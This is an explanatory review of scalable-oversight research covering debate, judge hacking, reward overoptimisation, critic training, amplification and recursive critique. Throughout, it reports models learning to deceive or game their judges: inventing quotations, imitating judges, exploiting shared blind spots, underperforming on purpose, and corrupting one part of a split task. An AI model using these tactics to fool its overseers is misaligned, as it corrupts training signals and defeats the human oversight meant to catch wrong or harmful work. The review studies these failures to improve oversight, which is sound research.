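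The researchers compared judges of three strengths using one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge, but debate beat cooperation by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones. This fits the idea that a judge needs some minimum ability to benefit from debate, but the evidence is weak because the differences are small and come from one pair. With the other pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, cooperation beat debate for both judges on every set of questions.

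### Debaters who exploit judges' biases

The arguments in most of these experiments came from models trained to be helpful and honest, which may have made the dishonest side less persuasive. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues gave one side an unfair advantage in style. Two models argued about who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote the speeches of either the true side or the false side to exploit a known human bias, such as the tendency to trust longer arguments or technical language.

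Across 369 participants, the rewriting shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study had too few participants to confirm an effect for any single bias.

The design doesn't support the strong claim in the title. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out a new fallacy or explain the jargon. Debate is supposed to protect the judge through such replies. The study also had no consultancy condition, so it can't show whether judges would have been easier or harder to manipulate without an opponent. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so the effect of a typical manipulation may be smaller.

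Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side, and they were less likely to have voted for it (48% against 63%). Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but they were asked about it after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Speaking order may explain the difference, but the study used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each one, so the two stories in which the true side went first may have been easier. Liu and colleagues would have to show each story in both orders to separate the two explanations.

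### What explains the differences

The judge's lack of evidence best explains when debate helps. Debate helped consistently when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge saw everything, the benefit was smaller and less reliable, and the critic's advantage over the judge is the most promising explanation for when debate helped. It accounts for the results on Elasky and colleagues' five pairings and for the small gain after they upgraded the judge. It also fits the finding that Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't benefit from debates between its own copies.

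However, a large gap between critic and judge isn't enough for debate to help. Gemma 7B, Gemma-3-4B and the small Qwen judge, which were among the weakest judges, gained nothing from debates between much stronger models. People judging unfamiliar scientific topics did benefit, although they knew less about the subject than any of these debaters. Debate may help judges who don't know the answer but can follow the argument, which would explain most of the results. The people in the hidden-text experiments were also in that position. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by varying a judge's knowledge and reasoning ability separately.

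The studies with people used factual questions, short stories or mysteries, while the studies of code and puzzles used only models, so we don't know whether a person would gain from a debate about a difficult program. The studies also used different baselines, so we can't directly compare the sizes of their gains.

In nearly all of these experiments, the honest side was as capable as the dishonest one, usually because both were copies of the same model. The results therefore show how a weak judge does with strong help, but not how it would do against an attacker stronger than any available honest critic. This is the largest gap in the evidence, and the Debate game of Engels and colleagues has it too.

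## Does the overseer's advantage survive when the system is trained against it?

In most debate experiments, the debaters have not been trained against the judge. When they are, the judge usually stays fixed while they learn to produce whatever scores well, so a flaw in the judge that hardly mattered at the start can end up determining most verdicts.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and the judge accepts all of those answers. The judge also rejects wrong answers, except for those written in a certain confident style, which make up 1% of all answers. The judge is therefore right 99% of the time. If the model learns to use that style whenever it can't solve a question, the judge accepts every answer and is right only 60% of the time. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

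### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise a language model against an imperfect reward model before the answers get worse. A reward model predicts human preferences as a single score. Because human labels would have cost too much, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans to supply the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimised language models against the smaller ones.

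They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero if the optimised model answers exactly as the original would and grows as its answers become less typical of the original. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true score is

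Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast the true score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. For best-of-n with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. By d = 4, the whole gain has disappeared, even though the reward model's score has kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

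Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the example, halving β to 0.125 doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. A better overseer therefore tolerates more optimisation, but under either formula enough optimisation still erases the gain.

The more capable language model didn't exploit the reward model any faster. When the researchers compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the true score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. However, they tested only these two sizes. They also warned that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that were.

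Developers can also replace the judge during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k equal stages, each with a reward model trained on fresh human labels, would add β × d × log k to the final true score. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, but the researchers didn't test this.

More preference data helps little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Extra optimisation is therefore wasted or harmful once K exceeds about log M. Doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

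The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise from one answer to another, but the formula still explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

### Judges that reason before scoring

These reward models score an answer without reasoning, whereas a language model can think before judging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such reasoning helps on general instructions that have no answer key, such as writing requests. The study treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. Smaller judges learned to imitate those scores, and three other models then trained to get high scores from the smaller judges.

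With judges that didn't reason, every model eventually earned high scores from its own judge and low ones from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges only delayed this. With judges that had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose as well, but a trained model with 8 billion parameters had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what the user asked. The researchers inspected 100 of its outputs, and all used the same strategy.

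The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The small model scored 89.6% there on creative writing, between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. Warning gpt-oss-120b about the trick in its instructions didn't help.

The trained model fooled two judges that were both much stronger in general, so practice against one judge can outweigh a large disadvantage in general ability. A slope that relates game ratings to general ability does not measure the effect of this practice.

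Testing the judges beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The largest judge without reasoning and a much smaller reasoning judge produced completely different results in training, even though they scored 87.8 and 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b and 0 is chance.

### Errors that fool several judges at once

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

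The new errors also fooled judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The system had learned to exploit blind spots that the judges shared, so a panel that works well against honest mistakes may offer much less protection when its verdict is the reward.

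But when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, only three of five runs showed hacking.

A short calculation shows where the danger is greatest. If a model's accuracy is a, the judge accepts a fraction f of its wrong answers and rejects a fraction m of its correct ones, then the judge overestimates its accuracy by

(1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap between how accurate a model looks to the judge and its true accuracy, a, can't exceed 1 − a. A model that is right 21% of the time can look up to 79 percentage points better than it is, and the measured gap was 73.5 points. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points out of a possible 16. Judge hacking can therefore inflate apparent accuracy most on tasks that the model usually gets wrong.

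Zhou also found a simple remedy, which was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge then accepted only about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was just told to recompute the answer. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer, and using the resulting verdict as the training reward prevented the hacking altogether.

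However, the judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself. On programming problems, writing a solution first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but hurt one with 1.7 billion, whose solutions were mostly wrong. The remedy protects an overseer that can already do the task, which makes it less useful for scalable oversight, where the overseer usually can't.

### Training with a critic

There is early evidence that debate might still help weaker overseers after models are trained to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about long texts, and the judges became more accurate. Training models for consultancy did not improve judges' accuracy.

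The most informative test so far is Google DeepMind's August 2026 experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. They used the correct answers to measure progress but not to train the model, except in one comparison run. The judge could solve 67% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

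The researchers compared three protocols:

- One turn: the proposer writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- Two turns: a critic comments on the solution before the judge decides.
- Three turns: the proposer also replies to the critic.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The same model learned both roles.

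Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference.

The higher peak is a modest benefit, and the evidence for it isn't quite as strong as it looks. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent. The figure for training on correct answers also comes from a single run.

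It matters more that accuracy didn't fall afterwards. Training without a critic achieves its best result, 72.6%, only if somebody stops it when accuracy peaks, and a developer without an answer key can't tell when that is.

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Like macro-F1, it penalises a judge that accepts nearly everything. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

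Without a critic, the proposer also learned to add remarks that imitated the judge or an opponent. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts but no longer used these tricks.

The researchers use only the proposer's first answer when they deploy the model. The critic exists to make the reward more accurate, so they can accept some unfair arguments from it as long as the proposer learns to solve problems correctly.

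### A weaker judge and an extra turn

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The normal judge had gained nothing from rebuttals, but with the weakened judge, each added turn, up to three, improved both the judge's reliability and the proposer's accuracy. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as the normal judge did with a critique alone.

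This is some of the best evidence that longer debates can make up for a weaker overseer. Elasky and colleagues had found that later turns hardly changed verdicts, but they cautioned that this result didn't rule out a benefit in training.

With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer replied with emphatic and accusatory language. The judge's verdicts improved anyway, so the rebuttal may have helped more by countering the critic's bluffs than by exposing real mistakes.

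The researchers also instructed the proposer to give wrong answers that would convince the judge. Training overcame the instruction, and accuracy nearly reached its usual peak with or without a critic, except when the proposer faced the weakened judge alone. They call this a mild test because the model was only instructed to misbehave. Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported in September 2026 that weaker judges and longer debates slowed models' recovery from deliberate underperformance.

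### When the critic hacks the judge

A critic is supposed to help the overseer, but training rewards it for winning, and it can exploit the judge's errors too. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, which had no limit on critique length, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, while letting the critic think privately without a limit. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but accuracy remained stable. They believe that without such restrictions, debate training with current models probably leads to judge hacking by default.

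Telling the critic to be honest didn't work. In one version, it had instructions to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving like a critic instructed to attack.

The drawback of a word limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. This may not matter much for a wrong step in a competition problem, but it would matter for a subtle flaw in a long research plan. The limit restricts good and bad arguments alike, so rules that specifically penalise false objections would be better.

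In a concurrent experiment by another group, the critic had more freedom. The DeepMind paper describes the experiment as similar in design, with a weaker judge and mathematics problems. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to make spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. With a weak judge, training with a critic still led to higher accuracy than training without one.

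The DeepMind researchers think the main difference was difficulty. The other group used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of the problems in the dataset, so they limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. DeepMind used harder problems and let its model reason freely. The critics in the other experiment could also write several hundred words, and they always spoke last. These conditions seem at least as likely to explain the spurious objections, given what happened in DeepMind's runs without a limit on critique length, but no experiment has separated their effect from that of difficulty.

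A model can improve while its judge gets worse, because training depends on whether correct answers receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones. A judge can make many mistakes and still preserve that difference.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of verdicts | Extra reward for being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 65% | 73% | 33 points |
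| Harsh | 50% | 5% | 68% | 45 points |

The harsh judge is less accurate but gives the proposer a stronger incentive to answer correctly. A critic that makes the judge too harsh therefore does less damage, up to a point, than a proposer that makes it too lenient. If the critic wins every time, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward, so the proposer has no signal to learn from. That probably explains the collapse in DeepMind's preliminary runs.

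### Selecting answers as a substitute for training

In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment compared protocols using best-of-n in place of training, because training runs are expensive. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read each exchange and gave the probability that the solution was correct.

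The researchers could now strengthen either side separately by selecting its most successful arguments. To strengthen the critic, they gave more weight to the critiques that lowered a solution's score most. To strengthen the proposer, they selected the solutions that scored best against those critiques. They then checked how often the selected solutions were correct.

The experiment used 28 problems from programming, abstract puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest improved accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On programming and Lean, accuracy fell while the judge's ratings rose. Adding a critic counteracted this judge hacking in both areas.

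Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean. They also raised the judge's approval of solutions more on Lean than in the other two areas, so the judge was probably giving too much credit to a confident defence. Letting the proposer think for longer helped more on Lean than debate did. Lean proofs don't need a language model judge, because the kernel can check them, but the result suggests that an extra turn can help the wrong side.

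Strengthening the critic made no clear difference to accuracy, and an ordinary critique already gave most of the benefit. In a follow-up analysis, much of the gain from sampling extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over them, and little from picking the most damaging ones. Developers could therefore get a good part of debate's benefit by collecting several ordinary critiques.

In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, training against a frozen critic did no better than training without one. The researchers concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

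The amount of optimisation may explain the disagreement. Picking the best of 20 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2, compared with about 10 in the largest best-of-n experiment by Gao and colleagues. A frozen critic may be good enough until the proposer learns to get around it, but selection on this scale can't show whether this is so. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might become useful only after the proposer has learned to do this.

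Its critics also had no private reasoning and weren't allowed to concede. They often raised false objections before finding a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them. Selection treats each problem separately, so it can't reproduce a trick that a model learns on one problem and applies to the rest.

### Which side learns faster

Tricks of that kind transfer easily to new problems. When the DeepMind team trained models on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. For the model that learned from the judge, the gap in reward between new and practised problems was much smaller. The researchers suggest that the judge makes the same mistakes on all kinds of problems, while mathematical skill depends more on the particular problem. If so, a model trained against a fixed judge without a critic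 will tend to learn persuasion faster than mathematics once the easier improvements are used up.

With a critic, the two sides were more evenly matched. To see which side was still improving, the researchers had proposers from one stage of training face critics from slightly earlier or later stages. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for about 40%. After that, neither consistently beat older versions of its opponent. But the word limit had limited the critic, which quickly gained the advantage without it, so which side learns faster depends on the rules as well as the task.

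The critic also learned to find errors more easily than to explain them. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, using the correct answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. A critic can therefore be much more accurate than the judge and still have trouble helping the judge reach the right verdict.

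Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, because researchers need an answer key to tell improvement from judge hacking. On competition mathematics, a critic with tight limits kept the overseer's judgment useful through a long training run. We don't know whether such a critic would also work for writing, research or advice, where there may be no single wrong step to point to. Liu and colleagues' experiment covered such tasks, and the models ended up hacking the judges, but the experiment didn't include a critic.

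The DeepMind team wants to try debate on tasks like these, and suggests using a stronger judge, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for the truth. Relying on that judge alone would be risky, because gpt-oss-120b had the same role in Liu and colleagues' experiment and gave its highest scores to outputs that were deceiving it.

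## Can amplification keep a weak overseer level with a stronger system?

In most of those training experiments, the judge stayed the same while the model it judged improved. Amplification is meant to avoid this mismatch. The overseer is a person working with copies of the current model, so the overseer improves whenever the model does.

### One round of amplification

Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert, X for the model, and Amplify(X) for the expert and several copies of the model working together. One round of their method goes as follows:

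1. H receives a question that is too hard to answer alone, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better.
2. H asks a copy of X a subquestion, such as which design would cost less to maintain, reads the answer and asks the next one.
3. After a fixed number of subquestions, H combines the answers into a verdict. This takes value judgments as well as facts, for example about how much extra cost a shorter journey is worth.
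4. X trains to give the same verdict directly, without the subquestions.
5. The improved X replaces the old copies, and the next round begins.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only simple questions, using what H already knows. X learns to copy those answers, which lets H answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns to copy those answers too. At every stage the amplified overseer is only modestly more capable than X, but it stays ahead. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data.

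According to Dung and Mai, the hope for safety is that everything the stronger model learns to do originates in human supervision. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds a safeguard in which the amplified human also inspects the model whenever its imitation target changes.

### Early tests on algorithms and novels

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, a fixed shuffle rearranges 64 items, and the question is where a given item ends up after, say, 40 shuffles. The expert asks where the item is after 20 shuffles, then where an item starting from that position would be after 20 more.

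The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers. A short program stood in for the human expert, so the researchers say the results are not evidence of whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

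*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) tested a simplified version of amplification on whole novels. A program cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised them. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People who hadn't read the book could judge each step by comparing a summary with the short text it was based on. A judgment from someone who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much.

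The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020. Readers rated just over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, a score they sometimes gave to human-written summaries. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps, because they contained errors from every level below.

The judges graded each summary only against the text directly below it, so they could not notice a false statement introduced at a lower level. But the tree of summaries let a person trace a suspicious claim back to the original passage. An overseer could use such a record even when the final summary is poor.

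Neither experiment included an attacker. Both tested only whether honest mistakes stay manageable.

### What the task has to be like

Amplification depends on four properties of the task:

- Each part is easier to answer, or at least easier to judge, than the whole.
- The overseer can judge a part without knowing the full context.
- The overseer can combine the answers correctly.
- Errors in the parts don't build up on the way to the final answer.

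Adding up a company's ledger has the first three properties, and careful checking can provide the fourth. Summarising a novel lacks the second. The model saw only a short passage of *Pride and Prejudice* and reported a marriage proposal, though the chapter makes it clear that the character was being asked to dance. Wu and colleagues also mention mystery novels, where the summary of an early chapter may omit a detail that seems trivial until much later.

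### How errors build up

Suppose a task has 64 parts, all of which must be right, and the model gets each part wrong 1% of the time. All 64 are right with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%.

The overseer can ask three copies about each part and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. All 64 majority answers are then right about 98% of the time. The improvement depends almost entirely on the errors being independent, which is unlikely for copies of one model.

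| Answers per part | Overlap between errors | All 64 parts right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 53% |
| 3 | None | 98% |
| 5 | None | 99.9% |
| 3 | Half of each copy's errors occur in all three | 72% |
| 3 | Complete | 53% |

Voting can also stop errors from growing as answers move up through several levels. Suppose every answer depends on two answers from the level below, each chosen by majority vote among three. If errors are independent and the answers are combined reliably, the error rate falls at each level as long as single answers are right more than about 80% of the time.

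With six levels, however, running every vote in full takes 46,656 answers at the bottom level instead of 64. Training avoids this because the model learns to answer questions at every level directly, so each new answer takes only six calls. But all six calls go to the same model, which makes shared errors more likely.

In EleutherAI's *factored cognition* experiment, GPT-3 worked through nested arithmetic expressions one step at a time, without voting. Errors accumulated quickly, and its accuracy fell from 66% with one level of nesting to 39% with two and 17% with three. Splitting the problem still helped at every depth, as GPT-3 managed only 15%, 4% and 2% when it had to answer directly.

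### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The 98% figure assumes that mistakes are random. An attacker can choose the one part that decides the outcome and give the same wrong answer in every copy. The vote on that part is then unanimous, the other 63 parts are correct, and the final answer is wrong every time. The copies can do this without communicating, as long as they follow the same rule when they see the same question.

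As with long arguments in debate, random checks rarely find a single corrupted part. Checking six of the 64 parts finds it only 9% of the time. Random checks work better against an attacker that keeps trying. If it corrupts one part in each of 30 tasks, six checks per task will catch it at least once about 95% of the time. That may be good enough when no single task can do much harm.

Splitting the task gives the overseer one possible defence. A copy asked only about a certain tram's maintenance cost may not know that a large contract depends on the answer, so it can't tell whether that answer is worth corrupting. But the attacker could still favour one manufacturer in every answer. Hiding the context also makes honest answers worse on tasks where the context matters.

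Training makes a successful attack more serious because the next model learns to imitate the corrupted verdict. That model then helps the overseer in the next round, much as an untrustworthy model in a chain of overseers can approve its successor. Christiano and colleagues say that no one needs to manage conflicting interests among the copies, since each is trained only to solve the problem it receives. That is a reasonable starting point for a weak model that has learned only from honest supervision, but it leaves out the case oversight is meant to handle, in which a strong model has other aims.

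### Work that may not split

Even without an attacker, much expert judgment may not divide into parts. A fault in a laser system may be easiest to fix by changing the software, but a specialist who sees only the laser and another who sees only the code may both miss this. Several experiments with human participants have tested factored cognition, the idea that people can solve complex problems by working on small, self-contained parts.

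In *solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment from autumn 2018 in which 103 programmers worked in relay on mathematical programming problems. Each worked for ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone new. They started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of total work. On one problem, a one-line bug remained until the end of a chain of 41 people because none of them had enough time to find it.

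This is weaker evidence against factored cognition than it seems, because many problems may have received too little time. The 48 hours average out to 72 minutes per problem, and one programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The players also worked in sequence instead of on separate parts. One participant recalled making the most progress when the previous player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder because it often required understanding the whole problem.

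The nonprofit Ought ran tests that did include an attacker. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the full review, one honest and one trying to make the judge accept a wrong answer. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question went to a new judge who faced the same problem on a smaller scale.

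Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably. Players didn't discover good ways of splitting questions just by trying to win. One tree of questions grew to 195 assignments for 22 people and still had no answer after two months. Ought then had the experts agree to explore a single branch, which made the game much more like a debate.

In a later experiment with simpler arguments, Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews and build arguments for claims about them. About half of the claims were false. Other experts added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step of an argument, and a claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

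| What judges saw | Accuracy on 49 claims |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% |
| Subclaims with quotations, one step at a time | 69% |

With subclaims, the judges accepted one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the rules for pooling judgments after seeing the data, and other rules gave accuracies as low as 55%. The sample is also too small to show that subclaims were better than quotations alone.

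The rejected true claims show how the overseer's own errors accumulate. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If pooled judges accept a valid step 81% of the time, about 41% of true claims survive 4.2 steps, which is close to the observed result. At that rate, only about one in 700,000 valid 64-step arguments would survive. The rule keeps out false claims, but it would make long arguments useless unless judges became far more reliable on each step.

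Some of the evidence was also hard to split up. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations calling the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review and hard to fit into a short quotation. In another argument, every subclaim looked reasonable, but together they didn't establish the conclusion, and the judges missed the gap. Better answers to the subclaims wouldn't have helped, because the problem was in how they were combined.

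### How strong the objection is

Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a problem doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy, the result is still a useful training signal. The copies can also work one after another, which suits tasks that people can't do in parallel. And the trained model may learn to treat a problem as a whole instead of solving it the way the expert does, because the splitting only produces its training examples.

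These replies work well against the complaint that dividing work wastes effort, but less well against the film reviews, where the important evidence was too spread out for any one judge to see. If the amplified overseer can't reach the right verdict, the model has no correct verdict to imitate.

Larger parts would help, and newer models make them possible. The version of GPT-3 that summarised novels could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, while many models in 2026 can read a whole novel. A human overseer still can't read everything such a model reads, so the size of a part now depends mostly on how much the person can read.

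Ought's experiments are weak evidence that amplification can't work, because the arguments were short and most participants had little practice. They are better evidence that splitting up a task takes skill, and that some tasks are much easier to split than others. Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 without testing the larger trees it hoped would do better.

### Critiques of critiques

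Recursive critique helps the overseer judge an answer without splitting the task. The idea is that a critique may be easier to judge than the answer it criticises, and a critique of that critique easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates. At the first level, a person read two answers to a question and wrote a judgment. At the second, another person read the answers and two of those judgments. At the third, a person read all of that material plus two second-level judgments.

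| High-school mathematics | Answers and critiques by people | By Qwen2.5-7B, harder questions | By Qwen2.5-72B, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person answers alone | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Judges two answers | 82.5% | 53.1% | 68.8% |
| Judges two critiques | 90.6% | 56.3% | 70.3% |
| Judges two critiques of critiques | 93.8% | 54.7% | 65.6% |

Each level uses more work than the one before, which could explain some of the impressive results in the first column. A majority vote among lower-level judgments, with about the same total effort as the third level, gave 91.2%, compared with 93.8% for the third level. That is a difference of less than two questions out of 64.

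When models wrote the answers and critiques, the third level did slightly worse than the second. With the larger model, the drop is equivalent to three questions out of 64, so it may be due to chance, but there is no sign that more levels keep helping. At the third level, people were right 65.6% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the model's own second-level critiques, so the people were adding very little by then. The models were also much weaker at critiquing critiques than at answering questions.

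All of these tests covered only honest errors. An attacker that writes both the answers and the critiques can defend the same false step at every level, and the person at the top may never see an objection to it.

### Weak critics for strong models

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual roles by having the weak model comment on the strong model's answer and letting the strong model decide how to revise it. The critic doesn't have to know the right answer. It may simply point out that the strong model has ignored a condition or should check a special case.

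| Test, June 2026 | Strong model alone | After a weak critique |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The large gain on instructions makes sense because even a weak model can detect that an answer breaks a rule about length or format. The gain in mathematics is two problems out of 60. The comparison also lacks a control in which the strong model revises its answer without any critique, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

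When the researchers reused critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones, the chance of answering a science question correctly at least once in four attempts fell to 68.2%, from 74.8% without critiques.

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as they would after a useful critique. Average accuracy on science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the last round of training. Instruction following improved from 61.6% to 68.7%. The researchers selected useful critiques by checking whether the revised answer was correct. An overseer who could do that for every training question would already have most of what it needs for oversight.

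The experiment included no attempts at deception. The method relies on the strong model trying to improve its answer, and an attacker could ignore good advice or make only a cosmetic change. Weak critics may therefore help a cooperative model do better work, but this study gives no reason to expect them to stop a hostile one.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

A difficult question may span several fields, so no single expert can answer it. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be quite sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from judgments like this.

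Each question has K possible answers, with one expert for each. A randomly chosen expert says whether the answer is the one in their field. If the expert says no, that option is ruled out. Let q be the share of these cases in which the model avoided the ruled-out option. Its accuracy is then approximately

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

The formula works because a wrong answer has a 1 in K − 1 chance of being the option the expert ruled out. With four options and q = 90%, the model's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

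These judgments carry less information than full answers, so the overseer needs more of them. Matching the precision of n correct answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) judgments. In the example, 386 judgments replace 100 correct answers. Yin and colleagues also improved AI agents' performance by using these accuracy estimates to guide an automatic search for better agents.

Multiple-choice questions suit this approach unusually well. Each expert can judge one option without understanding the others, and combining the judgments takes only arithmetic. Most real tasks don't come with a complete list of possible answers, and a flaw in a research plan may involve two fields, so that no expert in either one feels able to rule it out.

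The method also assumes that the experts are reliable. An error of one percentage point in q changes the estimated accuracy by three points when there are four options and by nine when there are ten. Yin and colleagues didn't test the method against an attacker. It estimates average accuracy, so a model that gave a harmful answer to one question in 1,000 would get almost the same estimate as one that never did.
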